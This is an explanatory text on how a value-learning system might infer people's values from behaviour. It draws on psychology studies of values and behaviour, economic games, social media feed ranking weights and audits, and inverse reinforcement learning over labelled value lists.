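Most of the evidence for Schwartz's circle, the three psychological needs and the lists of goals comes from people describing themselves, but a value learner mainly observes what people do. If people's answers predicted their actions well, a designer could use the surveys to set the learner's prior, then use Anna's behaviour to confirm or correct it. If they don't, the learner has to work out whether Anna misdescribes her values, fails to act on them or never gets the chance.

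### Which values show in everyday behaviour

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared all ten values on the circle with a wide range of common behaviours. For each value, they chose actions that should mainly express it, such as observing traditional holidays, and asked people how often they did them. Each set of actions correlated most strongly with the value it was meant to express, and also positively with the neighbouring values.

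The link between values and behaviour varied greatly from value to value. It was strong for tradition and stimulation but only marginal for benevolence, which people nearly everywhere rate as their most important value. The strongest correlations were above 0.62, according to a summary of the results in *Do 'good values' lead to 'good' health-behaviours?*. The participants were undergraduates. The links stayed strong when partners or peers rated the participants' behaviour, so they were not just a result of participants making their answers about values and behaviour match.

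The test may still be too easy, because saying you value tradition and saying you celebrate traditional holidays are nearly the same answer. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, avoided this problem by taking 209 everyday acts from an existing list not designed with values in mind. They asked 703 people how often they had done each act in the past year. The researchers found a clear pattern of related acts for four of the nineteen values in the newer version of the theory, a weak pattern for six and none for the other nine. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

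| Value | Link with acts chosen to express it (2003) | Pattern among the 209 acts (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Strong | Clear |
| Tradition | Strong | Clear |
| Self-direction | Moderate | Clear for thought, weak for action |
| Universalism | Moderate | Clear for nature, none for concern or tolerance |
| Hedonism | Moderate | Weak |
| Power | Moderate | Weak |
| Security | Marginal | Weak for societal, none for personal |
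| Conformity | Marginal | Weak for rules, none for interpersonal |
| Achievement | Marginal | None |
| Benevolence | Marginal | None |

The two columns agree well, considering how differently the researchers chose the acts. But the second study was exploratory. Pairing 209 acts with nineteen values gives 3,971 correlations, and some would look strong by chance. Most of the weak patterns consisted of acts that people with a given value tended to avoid. For example, people who cared about deciding their own actions took part in fewer religious practices. A learner should therefore pay attention to what Anna regularly declines to do.

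Skimina and colleagues also studied values in the moment. Seven times a day for a week, they asked 374 people what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important nine values had been to them while doing it. People reported 9,416 acts, about half the number possible had they answered every prompt. The researchers distinguish a value trait, how much someone cares about a value in general, from a value state, how much it matters to them during one activity. For example, someone who cares deeply about friends may not think of them while filling in a tax return.

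The phone study found meaningful links between activities and value states, but it can't show that the values caused the activities. People reported both at the same time, so someone who had just helped a child with homework might have said caring was important because they saw that help as caring.

### Whether norms hide people's values

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms explain why some values are only weakly linked to behavior. If everyone expects you to help a friend who is ill, you will probably help whether or not you care much about benevolence. There is less pressure to go skydiving, so people who do it mostly want excitement.

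Research on empathy fits this explanation. *Explorations in Reported Moral Behaviors, Values, and Moral Emotions in Four Countries* describes a study in which values were much more closely related to empathy among men than among women. Many societies expect women to be empathetic, so a woman may show empathy because of her role, whereas a man who shows it is more likely to value it.

Direct tests have mostly failed to support this explanation of why some values are only weakly linked to behaviour. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) report in *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* that Schwartz and his colleagues tested it in four countries and found support only in Italy, and that an earlier study by Schwartz and Butenko did not support it either. Yang and colleagues then tested it with 532 people, mostly students, from 31 ethnic minorities and again found no support. They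 did find links between values and behaviour, as 13 of the 19 values correlated most strongly with the behaviours that should express them or with neighbouring ones.

Some of the weakness may just be statistical, because correlations depend on how much people differ. Suppose a person's helpfulness equals how much they value benevolence plus random influences with a standard deviation of 1. If benevolence also has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.71. If nearly everyone values benevolence highly and its standard deviation is only 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.29, even though valuing benevolence more still makes each person more helpful by the same amount. A designer who dropped benevolence from the learner's list because of this low correlation would be making a serious mistake.

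The link between a value and behaviour also depends on how much a person cares about that value. *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) estimated the link at different levels of importance in a large and varied sample. Small differences in importance went with larger differences in behaviour among people who gave a value high importance, but the link was weak among people who gave it little. A learner should therefore be able to infer more about Anna's behaviour from knowing that tradition is one of her highest values than from knowing exactly how little she cares about power. This need not conflict with Bardi and Schwartz's finding that benevolence, the most popular value, is only marginally linked to behaviour, because they compared one value with another, while Lee and colleagues compared people who cared more or less about the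 same value.

Cultures also differ in how strictly they enforce their norms. *The Moderating Effect of Cultural Tightness on the Influence of Personal Values* (Elster and Ron, 2025) tested whether this changes how much values influence environmental behaviour, using experiments that prompted people to think about either their values or social norms. In loose settings, where people tolerate deviance, only values affected what people intended to do. In tight settings, both values and norms did, although the researchers had expected norms to take over. The results were consistent across a study of 762 people that measured tightness and another of 564 that manipulated it. However, the effects did not carry over to what people actually did.

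### What a correlation of 0.3 says about one person

Lee and colleagues describe the usual links between values and behaviour as weak to moderate. Psychologists regard a correlation of 0.3 as respectable, but it allows only vague predictions about an individual. In *Does a correlation say anything about an individual?*, Mõttus calculated that with that correlation, if we divide people at the midpoint on each measure, about 60% fall in the same half on both, compared with 50% by chance.

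Dividing people into thirds shows more clearly what a learner would know about Anna. Suppose she is in the top third for benevolence, and benevolence has a correlation of 0.3 with helping neighbours. She then has a 46% chance of being in the top third for helping, compared with 33% if we knew nothing about her, and a 22% chance of being in the bottom third. If she is in the middle third for benevolence, she is about equally likely to be in any third for helping, so her score is almost no use for predicting how much she helps. The correlation has to reach 0.4 before someone in the top third on one measure has at least a 50% chance of being in the top third on the other.

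A value learner usually has to make the opposite inference, from behaviour to values, and the same limit applies. Suppose Anna helps her neighbours one standard deviation more than the average person does. If both measures follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.3, the best estimate is that she values benevolence 0.3 standard deviations more than average, and there is a 62% chance that she values it more than average. With a correlation of 0.62, like those for tradition, that chance would be 79%. One general tendency in her behaviour should therefore only slightly change a prior about what she would say she values.

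The learner can do better by watching people for longer, because values predict how people spend a year better than what they do on a given evening. Suppose a value has a correlation of only 0.15 with helping on any one day, because helping depends heavily on who needs help and how busy people are. If helping on one day has a correlation of 0.1 with helping on another, the value will have a correlation of 0.39 with average helpfulness over twenty days.

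Considering several values together also helps. The four-country study by Schwartz and his colleagues found that actions often depend on trade-offs between values. Skimina and colleagues summarise this as values on one side of the circle promoting an action and values on the other side inhibiting it. Suppose Anna and her brother care equally about strangers, but he cares much more about being rich. A learner that considered only universalism would predict that they donate the same amount, while one that also considered power would predict that he donates less.

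Some actions have opposite motives in different people. Skimina and colleagues describe earlier work that calls such behaviours value-ambivalent. Anna may work late because she wants to get ahead, and a colleague may do so because the team needs help. If half the staff have each motive, ambition might have a correlation with overtime of 0.5 among those who want to get ahead, −0.5 among those who want to help, and close to zero overall. A survey would then make overtime look unrelated to values, although it would be good evidence about Anna's values to anyone who knew which group she was in.

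### Dividing money in 15 small societies

Most of these studies rely on people's reports of their own behaviour, but researchers can also watch people make choices. One common measure of generosity, the Triple Dominance Measure, asks people to divide points with a stranger. In a typical question they can take 480 and give 480, take 540 and give 280, or take 480 and give 80. The first option is the most generous, the second gives the chooser the most, and the third puts the chooser furthest ahead. In *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*, Nezlek (2024) gave this measure and a values questionnaire to 1,655 university students. Those who chose generously rated benevolence, universalism and conformity higher, while the others rated pleasure, achievement and power higher. Stated values therefore match simple choices on average, although points are easier to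 give away than money.

The best-known games with real money are reported in *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), a study of 15 small-scale societies of hunters, gardeners, herders and farmers by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues. They used the ultimatum game, which each pair of players plays only once. One player receives a sum of money, often worth a day's pay or more, and offers part of it to an anonymous player from the same community. If the second player accepts, they divide the money as offered, and otherwise neither gets anything.

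If both players want only money, the second player should accept any offer above zero, because something is better than nothing. The first player should foresee this and offer as little as possible. This prediction failed in every society studied.

It failed differently across societies, though. Average offers ranged from about 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to about 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Students in industrial countries usually offer 40 to 50%. The Machiguenga nearly always accepted low offers, while the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea often refused offers, even some of more than half. In their communities, accepting a large gift can create an obligation, so a generous offer may be unwelcome.

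A selfish player may make a large offer to avoid a refusal. Suppose there are 10 coins, and the second player always accepts an offer of 5 but accepts an offer of 2 only half the time. Offering 5 earns the first player 5 coins, while offering 2 earns 4 on average (0.5 × 8), so a selfish player would offer 5. This explanation works badly for the Ache of Paraguay, who offered about half on average although nobody refused an offer. They may have expected refusals that never came, or they may have thought that sharing was right.

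Henrich and his colleagues ranked the societies by how much people traded in markets and by how much they gained from working with people outside their families. Offers tended to be larger where either was greater, and the two together explained a substantial part of the differences between societies. In Lamalera, for example, a whale hunt needs a large crew, and people divide the catch by detailed rules. Age, sex, wealth and other individual characteristics did not explain who offered more.

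Rankings of 15 societies are weak evidence by themselves. In 2010 the researchers published new experiments in *Science*, measuring market trade by the share of their food that people bought. Offers were again more equal where people bought more of their food. Markets may teach people to deal fairly with strangers, but fair dealing may also make trade easier, and these studies don't show which came first.

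People sometimes treated a game as a situation they already knew. The Orma of Kenya called a game in which everyone could contribute to a shared pot the harambee game, after their custom of collecting money for projects such as schools. *Personal Values and Behavior* (2010) argues more generally that culture determines what a behaviour means, so similar acts can have different meanings in different places. A learner that watched an Orma player contribute might infer unusual kindness towards strangers, when the player was doing what people there do at a harambee. The learner's features have to describe the choice as the player understood it.

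### Asking about choices instead of character

Few people can take part in such games, so economists looked for survey questions that would predict how people play them. To build the Global Preferences Survey, Armin Falk, Anke Becker and their colleagues asked students in Bonn many possible questions and had them make choices with real money at stake. For each preference, they kept the questions that together best predicted those choices.

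*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018) covers about 80,000 people in 76 countries, most of them in nationally representative samples of around 1,000. Most research on values relies on students and volunteers, so this is a great improvement. The survey measures patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and two kinds of reciprocity (returning favours and punishing unfair treatment). Some questions ask what people would do in a specific situation, such as whether they would choose a sum of money today or a larger one in a year, or how much of a windfall they would give to a good cause. Others ask people to describe themselves, such as how willing they generally are to take risks.

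The answers are related to what people report doing. Patient people save more and have more education, people willing to take risks are more likely to be self-employed, and altruistic people are more likely to donate and volunteer.

However, the original test compared survey answers with paid choices only among students in Germany. Michal Bauer, Julie Chytilová and Edward Miguel repeated it with people on low incomes in Nairobi and published the results in 2020. Questions about specific choices predicted the paid choices well for patience, risk and altruism, but self-descriptions did not. A value learner should therefore be cautious about how people describe themselves. Anna may answer "Are you a patient person?" by comparing herself with her friends, while a choice between two sums of money means much the same to her as to a stranger.

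These six measures belong in different parts of the learner's model. Altruism can be a weight in the reward function. Trust is closer to a belief about how other people will behave, and patience determines how much a person discounts the future. Skalse and Abate proved that a small mistake about discounting can make the inferred reward badly wrong, so independent evidence about patience would be very useful.

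A person's country provides little of that evidence. Differences between countries account for only about 7 to 14% of the variation in each of the six measures, and the rest is between people in the same country. An assistant that estimated its users' patience, including Anna's, from their nationality would therefore be wrong about most of them. Measurement error exaggerates this contrast, because errors in individual answers count as variation within a country but mostly cancel out in a national average. Even if half of all the variation were error, differences between countries would account for at most about 28% of the rest. Fischer and Schwartz reached a similar conclusion about basic values.

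### When behaviour reveals the norm or the budget

A strong norm can make an action almost worthless as evidence of what a person values. Suppose half the people in Anna's town care deeply about honouring the dead. When a neighbour dies, 98% of them attend the funeral, but so do 96% of the other townspeople, because people would talk if they stayed away. If Anna attends, the chance that she cares deeply rises from 50% to only 50.5%. If she stays away, it falls to 33%, so breaking the norm is much more informative than following it, unless she was ill.

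A learner that didn't know about the norm might assume that only half of those who don't care deeply would attend. After seeing Anna at five funerals, it would then be 97% sure that she cares deeply, when the correct figure is about 53%. This calculation requires only that some actions be nearly compulsory, so it holds even if Bardi and Schwartz are wrong that norms explain the weak correlations across the whole circle.

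The learner should look instead at what Anna does when nobody expects anything of her. If she still visits the widow every week the next winter, after the other neighbours have stopped, that is good evidence that she cares about the widow. Going to the funeral is weak evidence of concern, but the learner should not conclude from this that Anna would be glad to miss it. She may endorse the norm of attending, and Schwartz's list of values includes both conformity and tradition.

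Poverty causes a different problem because it removes options. *The effect of counterfactual treatment on the consistency between ethnic minority values* lists money, time and institutions among the constraints that can lead people to act against their values. If only one option is left, the Boltzmann rule gives it a probability of 1 whatever the rewards are, so the learner can't infer anything about the person's values from seeing them take it.

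Suppose Kwame, the trader in Ghana, pays for extra lessons for his daughter in 5 months out of 100. A learner that assumes he could have paid every month concludes, at β = 1, that he values the lessons 3 units less than keeping the money. But rent and stock left him with nothing to spend in the other 95 months, so he paid for the lessons every time he could afford them. A record of purchases, or of clicks on the posts a platform displayed, usually doesn't show which options were unavailable to the person.

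Behaviour can still give evidence of people's values when circumstances constrain it. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern, with stronger links at higher levels of importance, even for heavily constrained behaviours such as how much of their spending people devote to clothes and shoes. A learner could compare Kwame with traders with similar incomes, or see what changes after a good month. It could also ask him what he would do with an extra month's profit. The results from Nairobi suggest that it would learn more from this than from asking whether he is a generous father.

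## Social media feeds that rank by clicks or by stated values

Social media companies already run something like a value learner. Their recommender systems, which choose the posts each user sees, record what the user does and predict what will interest them next. The designers rarely state a theory of motivation, but they usually treat clicks, replies, viewing time and other engagement as revealed preference, which implies that people want whatever holds their attention.

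### How a feed turns attention into a score

In August 2026, X (formerly Twitter) published the working code for its main feed, including the weights it uses to rank posts. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that a model makes about sixty predictions for each post the feed might show Anna, such as how likely she is to reply and how many seconds she will look at the post. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link. Clicking "not interested" has a weight of −43.2, and reporting the post has a weight of −234.

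The weights multiply the probability that the viewer will take an action, not the number of people who have taken it, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A given viewer is over a thousand times less likely to report the average post than to like it, so the probability of a report needs a large weight to have much effect on the score.

The table applies four of the weights to invented predictions for two posts, both from accounts Anna follows.

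| Prediction for Anna | Weight | Museum's photo of a painting | Commentator's angry post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 40% (+0.20) | 10% (+0.05) |
| Reply | 5 | 2% (+0.10) | 8% (+0.40) |
| Seconds of viewing | 0.004 | 5 (+0.02) | 30 (+0.12) |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% (−0.04) | 0.5% (−0.22) |
| Score | | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The angry post ranks higher, although Anna is four times as likely to like the painting and five times as likely to ask for fewer posts like the angry one.

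This score is a weighted sum, like the reward function in inverse reinforcement learning, but X does not infer the weights from Anna's behaviour. The model learns only to predict her actions, and the company decides how much each action counts as a sign that she wants the post. The company also keeps changing the weights. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a like had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72 by early December 2026.

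X seems to accept that some engagement is poor evidence of what people want. Mick describes new labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. If a post were labelled as fishing for replies, its predicted replies would no longer raise its score, although Mick could not confirm from the public code that X had switched this rule on. In value-learning terms, the rule is a small correction to the planner, because Anna may reply to a provocative post without wanting to see more like it.

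### A user with two systems

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who judges by the guest's behaviour will refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been fine.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive system and a reflective one. When a post appeals to the impulsive system, the user goes on to the next post automatically. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it allows for the time that the impulsive system will waste. Four numbers describe the situation:

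- v is the average value of a post to the reflective system while it is still interested.
- W is the value of what the user could do instead in the time it takes to view a post.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the reflective system still wants more.
- p is the probability that a post makes the impulsive system continue, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

While the reflective system is interested, the user views 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that, the user stays only as long as the impulsive system does, which adds p/(1 − p) posts on average. Each of these costs W and brings no benefit. So for a user who opens the app:

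Expected posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away. The table shows what happens to Anna when v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Posts viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 4/5 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Even more moreish | 4/5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

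Making the feed more moreish nearly doubles Anna's time on it but removes four-fifths of the benefit. At p = 0.9 she would view 14 posts and lose 4 units, so she would delete the app. A company that raised p gradually would see engagement climb until she suddenly left. If it instead made posts that interested her for longer, she would also view nine, so the company could not tell from the length of her visits whether it had helped or harmed her.

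Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company wants only to make its users happy, so the harm in their model comes from a wrong theory of motivation. Changing the company's incentives would not remove that harm, and neither would banning tempting posts. If the posts that tempt Anna are also better posts, engagement and benefit can rise together for a while before benefit stops rising with engagement.

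The model shows that engagement can mislead, but it doesn't show how often this happens. It also treats the reflective system's preferences as the user's real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. That assumption is plausible for someone who keeps scrolling and hates it, but less plausible for someone who enjoys silly videos and thinks, out of guilt, that she should be reading about economics.

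If the model is right, how often Anna returns is a better sign of the benefit she gets than how long she stays, because she uses her reflective system to decide whether to return. Some researchers have built a recommender on this principle. But people also open apps on impulse, often while waiting for something else, so return visits are better evidence than viewing time but still unreliable.

### An audit of Twitter

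Published weights show only part of how a feed behaves, because the model learns its predictions from data about users. *Twitter showed us its algorithm what does it tell us*, a Knight First Amendment Institute piece about an earlier code release, points out that two models with the same algorithm but different data will differ more than two with the same data but different algorithms. Researchers therefore have to look at what real users see to find out what a feed favours.

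Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, which *PNAS Nexus* published in 2025. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order, reporting what emotions each post's author expressed, how the post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also reported whether the post expressed hostility to the other side.

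The comparison with recent posts matters because people choose whom to follow. If Anna follows angry commentators, an angry feed may be what she asked for. Both sets of posts reflected each person's choice of accounts, yet the algorithm still selected angrier posts. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Algorithm's posts compared with the most recent posts |
|---|---|
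| Anger expressed, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political posts | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

People therefore wanted the algorithm's choices slightly more overall, but wanted its political choices less. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. A learner that treated this extra time as revealed preference would conclude that the algorithm was serving people well, but people's own answers about political posts contradict that conclusion.

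The researchers then simulated a feed that ranked the same posts, about twenty per person, by whether the person wanted to see posts like them. The ten highest-ranked posts were less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's selection, mainly because the simulated feed dropped posts from the other political side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. The share of posts attacking the other side stayed about the same.

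This result complicates the idea that an impulsive system draws people to conflict while a reflective system leads them to prefer civility. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate. They contrast their finding with research on Facebook by Amanda Agan and colleagues, who defined groups by race or religion and found that ranking by stated preference reduced favouritism. Asking people what they want can remove some biases but preserve others that they endorse.

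When users wanted two posts equally, the researchers had the simulated feed favour the one without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile posts without showing people more posts from their own side. It also added a value that users had not chosen, so the designer of such a feed would have to defend that value on grounds other than users' choices.

The audit has important limits. It captured each person's feed at one moment, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The simulated feed had only twenty posts to choose from, so it may have had few civil posts from the other side to show. The changes in how people felt about their opponents may also fade. A 2023 study of Facebook and Instagram found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

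### Letting people choose the values in their feed

Anna would soon get tired of answering if a company asked her about every post. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025) instead let people choose how much of each of Schwartz's nineteen values they wanted to see. GPT-4o, a language model, scored each post on every value from 0 (absent) to 6 (strongly expressed). Each value also had a weight between −1 and 1, and the software ranked each post by the weighted sum of its scores.

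Suppose Anna sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.5 and dominance to −1, and leaves the other values at 0. A post about volunteers repairing a village church might score 3 for caring and 6 for tradition, so its total is 3 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 6. A post in which a businessman boasts of crushing his rivals might score 5 for dominance and 0 for the other two, so its total is 5 × −1 = −5.

A post that attacks a value scores 0 for it, just like a post unrelated to that value. A post mocking church weddings would get the same score for tradition as a weather forecast, so Anna could not use the tradition slider to push it down.

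The researchers tested whether people could recognise the difference on their own X feeds. In the first study, 141 Americans filled in Schwartz's questionnaire, and the software ranked the posts in their feeds by one of their highest values at a time. Participants saw the re-ranked feed beside X's own ranking, without labels, and had to say which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were right 90% of the time for caring but only 47% for interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others).

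In the second study, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one value correctly identified their feed 72.6% of the time, and those who changed several, 61.5%. If everyone who didn't recognise their feed guessed at even odds, about 45% of the first group and 23% of the second recognised it. A feed that mixes several values, as almost anyone's would, is therefore hard to tell from the ordinary one, even for the person who designed it.

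Nevertheless, the new rankings were very different from X's, with almost no correlation (0.06) among the 47 people who could move all nineteen sliders. X's ranking gave most prominence to pleasure and novelty, and values with a personal focus appeared more than twice as strongly as those with a social focus. People's own settings especially promoted posts about the welfare of others. But the software could only rearrange posts that X's algorithm had already selected, and people can recognise a feed without preferring it or benefiting from it.

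People's slider settings correlated only 0.39 on average with their questionnaire answers. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, but what people value in life may also differ from what they want to read about. Someone might care deeply about their family's safety but not want to see any posts about burglars.

### A longer list of values

Schwartz's list does not include humour or accuracy, which matter a great deal in a feed. Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, collected 145 values from six earlier lists, including Maslow's needs and a list written for recommender systems. They removed values that a reader could not identify in a single post, such as diversity of content, and then merged those that tended to appear in the same posts, which left 78. A language model scored each post 0, 1 or 2 on the values a user had selected, and a browser extension reordered the user's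 X feed within seconds.

Twelve people tried both a single list and the full library, and ten preferred the library. In a larger experiment, 257 people used either the library or one of the six lists for ten minutes. Both groups tended to raise cheerfulness, usefulness and wisdom, and to lower spam and restraint.

The most useful result for value learning is that people who had only one list gave equality an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more choice used narrower values instead, such as compassion or broad-mindedness. If so, even a weight that people set themselves depends on what else is on the list. A learner that moved Anna's weight for equality from one list to another could badly misrepresent her.

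Merging values can also limit what users can ask for. If posts about friendship were usually also funny, the procedure might combine the two, and Anna could no longer ask for friendship without the jokes. The researchers accept this trade-off to keep the list manageable. Even so, participants who had a single list named values that were missing from both the list and the library, including the accumulation of wealth.

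### Disagreement about what a post expresses

All these feeds depend on the scores that a language model gives each post. In *Whose Values?* (2025), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested how much people agree on such scores. They had 1,079 Americans rate 5,211 posts from real X feeds for Schwartz's nineteen values. Participants first completed training and had to pass a short test, but the average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was still only 0.20.

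One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone agreed that it strongly expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition. They disagreed about humility, because some read the post as a reminder not to judge others too quickly. Across all posts, people disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability, and least about personal security and dominance.

The figure of 0.20 overstates the disagreement. Most posts express few values. If two people each see one value in a post but choose different ones, the correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other seventeen are absent. If both see no values, they agree perfectly, but the calculation leaves the post out. The figure is therefore most useful for comparing ways of predicting a person's ratings.

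| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with a person's ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.17 |
| Another person | 0.20 |
| Average of the other raters | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that people agreed about | 0.29 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the person | 0.33 |

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o's scores were closer to the average rating than a typical person's. Both findings can be true. Suppose three people rate a post 0, 3 and 6 for caring. A model that gives it 3 matches the average but is three points off for two of the three readers. If Anna is one of those two, her caring slider will not work as she expects, however accurate the model is on average.

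For the last row of the table, the researchers asked each person 25 questions about posts that had divided earlier raters, and used the answers to adjust the model's scores. This took modest effort and clearly improved the results. But inferring values from such ratings is difficult, because for eight of the nineteen values, how much people cared about a value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. If Anna says that a post is about achievement, the learner gets information about both the post and Anna, and has to separate the two.

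### Two readings of a late night

Suppose Anna stays up until one in the morning reading an argument about immigration, news of a former classmate's promotion and reports of burglaries in her town on her social media feed. A feed that ranks by engagement will show her more posts like these the next night.

A learner that assumed Kenrick's seven motives would attribute Anna's attention to the argument to affiliation, to the promotion to status, and to the burglaries to self-protection. Some support for this reading comes from a theory by William Brady and colleagues, which Milli and colleagues describe. According to the theory, people have biases towards prestigious, in-group, moral and emotional information, perhaps because attending to it was once adaptive, and feeds exploit these biases. The anger in the posts Twitter selected fits the theory. But the learner still has to decide whether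 Anna's attention reveals motives it should serve, in which case it would show her more burglary reports, or a mismatch between old instincts and a modern feed, in which case it would try to get her to put the phone down.

A learner that assumed Schwartz's values would start from Anna's answers. If she puts benevolence and tradition first and stimulation near the bottom, the hour of scrolling looks like a failure of her planner. The learner could also raise its estimate of how much she values stimulation, but that would be risky because X's feeds contain many posts that express novelty and pleasure, and she would see a lot of them whatever she cared about. And if she works all day and looks after her mother in the evening, this may be the only hour she has to herself, and scrolling might be how she exercises her autonomy.

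The two readings can also be combined. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, evolved biases could help explain which posts are moreish, while Anna's values help determine what her reflective system wants. But the division is not strict, since people in the Twitter audit favoured their own political side even when they answered deliberately.

The platform could ask her the next day, when she is rested, what she wants to see. She may say she wants the burglary reports, because she has been meaning to fix a window, but never wants to see the argument again, even though both kept her awake equally long.

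## Value lists inside learning algorithms and language models

In the experimental feeds, people set the weights on a list of values themselves. An AI could also infer the weights from what people do. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that first learns what each value on a list means in a particular setting, then how much each person cares about it.

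### From labels to weights

The designer first supplies labels for the values by hand, such as "efficiency" and "sustainability". The learner then needs a score for how well an option serves each value. In the researchers' example, a driver can take a short route through a congested city or a slightly slower one by motorway. The scores are negative because both routes use time and fuel.

| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) | Total with weights of 2 and 1 |
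|---|---|---|---|
| City | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

A driver with these weights cares twice as much about efficiency but still takes the slower motorway, because it saves so much fuel. A single choice therefore doesn't show which value matters most to someone.

As in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a person's reward is a weighted sum, but here each term is the reward function for one value. For every action in every situation, the learner stores a vector with one reward per value. These vectors are the same for everyone, and people differ only in how much weight they give each value.

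The first algorithm learns the vector from comparisons, in which experts judge how much better one route serves a single value. Behaviour alone would be less informative, because someone who always picks the best route never reveals which of the others is worse. For the two routes above, the efficiency rating would be:

exp(−1.8) / [exp(−1.8) + exp(−2.1)] = 0.57

A rating of 0.5 would mean that the routes were equally efficient. The ratings follow the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, but here the rule expresses the strength of a judgement instead of the probability of a choice. A neural network adjusts its scores until they reproduce the ratings. The strength matters because the learner will later add the values together. Given only that the city route was faster and the motorway used less fuel, it could not predict which one this driver would take.

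The second algorithm keeps the scores fixed and infers one agent's weights from its behaviour. It picks initial weights, simulates an agent with them, and compares how often the simulated and observed agents take each action in each situation. It then adjusts the weights until these frequencies match.

### Simulated firefighters and drivers

The researchers first tested the method on simulated firefighters in a burning high-rise, with seven possible actions and 1,200 possible situations. The firefighters valued professionalism, which means following good practice, and proximity, which means saving as many lives as possible even at great risk. After 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learner's scores ranked pairs of action sequences correctly at least 98.7% of the time. The researchers then simulated six firefighters who weighted the two values differently, and the learner's estimates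 were wrong by at most 0.002.

The other test used simulated drivers on a map of 714 road segments based on Shanghai, with comfort as a third value. The learner reproduced the drivers' route choices perfectly but got some of their weights wrong. One driver gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67, while the learner inferred about 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45. Faster roads also tended to save fuel, so different weights on efficiency and sustainability led to the same routes. The mistake would matter if the city opened a road that was fast but wasted fuel.

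The conditions favoured the learner. The researchers programmed the agents to act on exactly the values on the list and to use anything else only to break ties. They also gave the learner each agent's full policy instead of a sample of its trips, which nobody could do for a real driver. And they assumed that everyone agrees on what each value means, though they accept that this may not hold in a multicultural society. It may not hold within a single country either, since Americans who rated the values in posts on X agreed only slightly with each other.

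### A value without a label

Fixed labels make the results easy to read and compare. If the learner gives comfort a weight of 0.1, Anna can say that this is wrong, and a designer can compare her weights with her brother's. A neural network that mapped situations directly to rewards might predict her routes equally well, but it would not give her labeled weights to check.

The disadvantage is that the learner can explain a person's choices only with the values on its list. Suppose Anna takes the motorway because she can see the sea from it, and doesn't care about fuel, but the learner's list contains only efficiency and sustainability. The motorway scores 0.8 higher than the alternative on sustainability and 0.3 lower on efficiency. If w is the share of the weight on sustainability, the motorway wins when 0.8w > 0.3(1 − w), so the learner infers that w is above 0.27. It will keep predicting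 her route correctly, but if an inland road opens that uses even less fuel, an assistant relying on these weights may send her that way and she will lose her view.

The learner adds the weight of an unlisted value to whichever listed value tends to accompany it in the options the learner sees. Roughly, if each extra unit of sustainability comes with b extra units of sea view, the learner adds b times the weight of the view to the weight of sustainability. If b is zero, Anna's love of the sea looks like random error. The listed value may be unrelated in meaning to the missing one. If the road by the sea had instead been the fastest, the learner would have attributed Anna's choice to a wish to save time.

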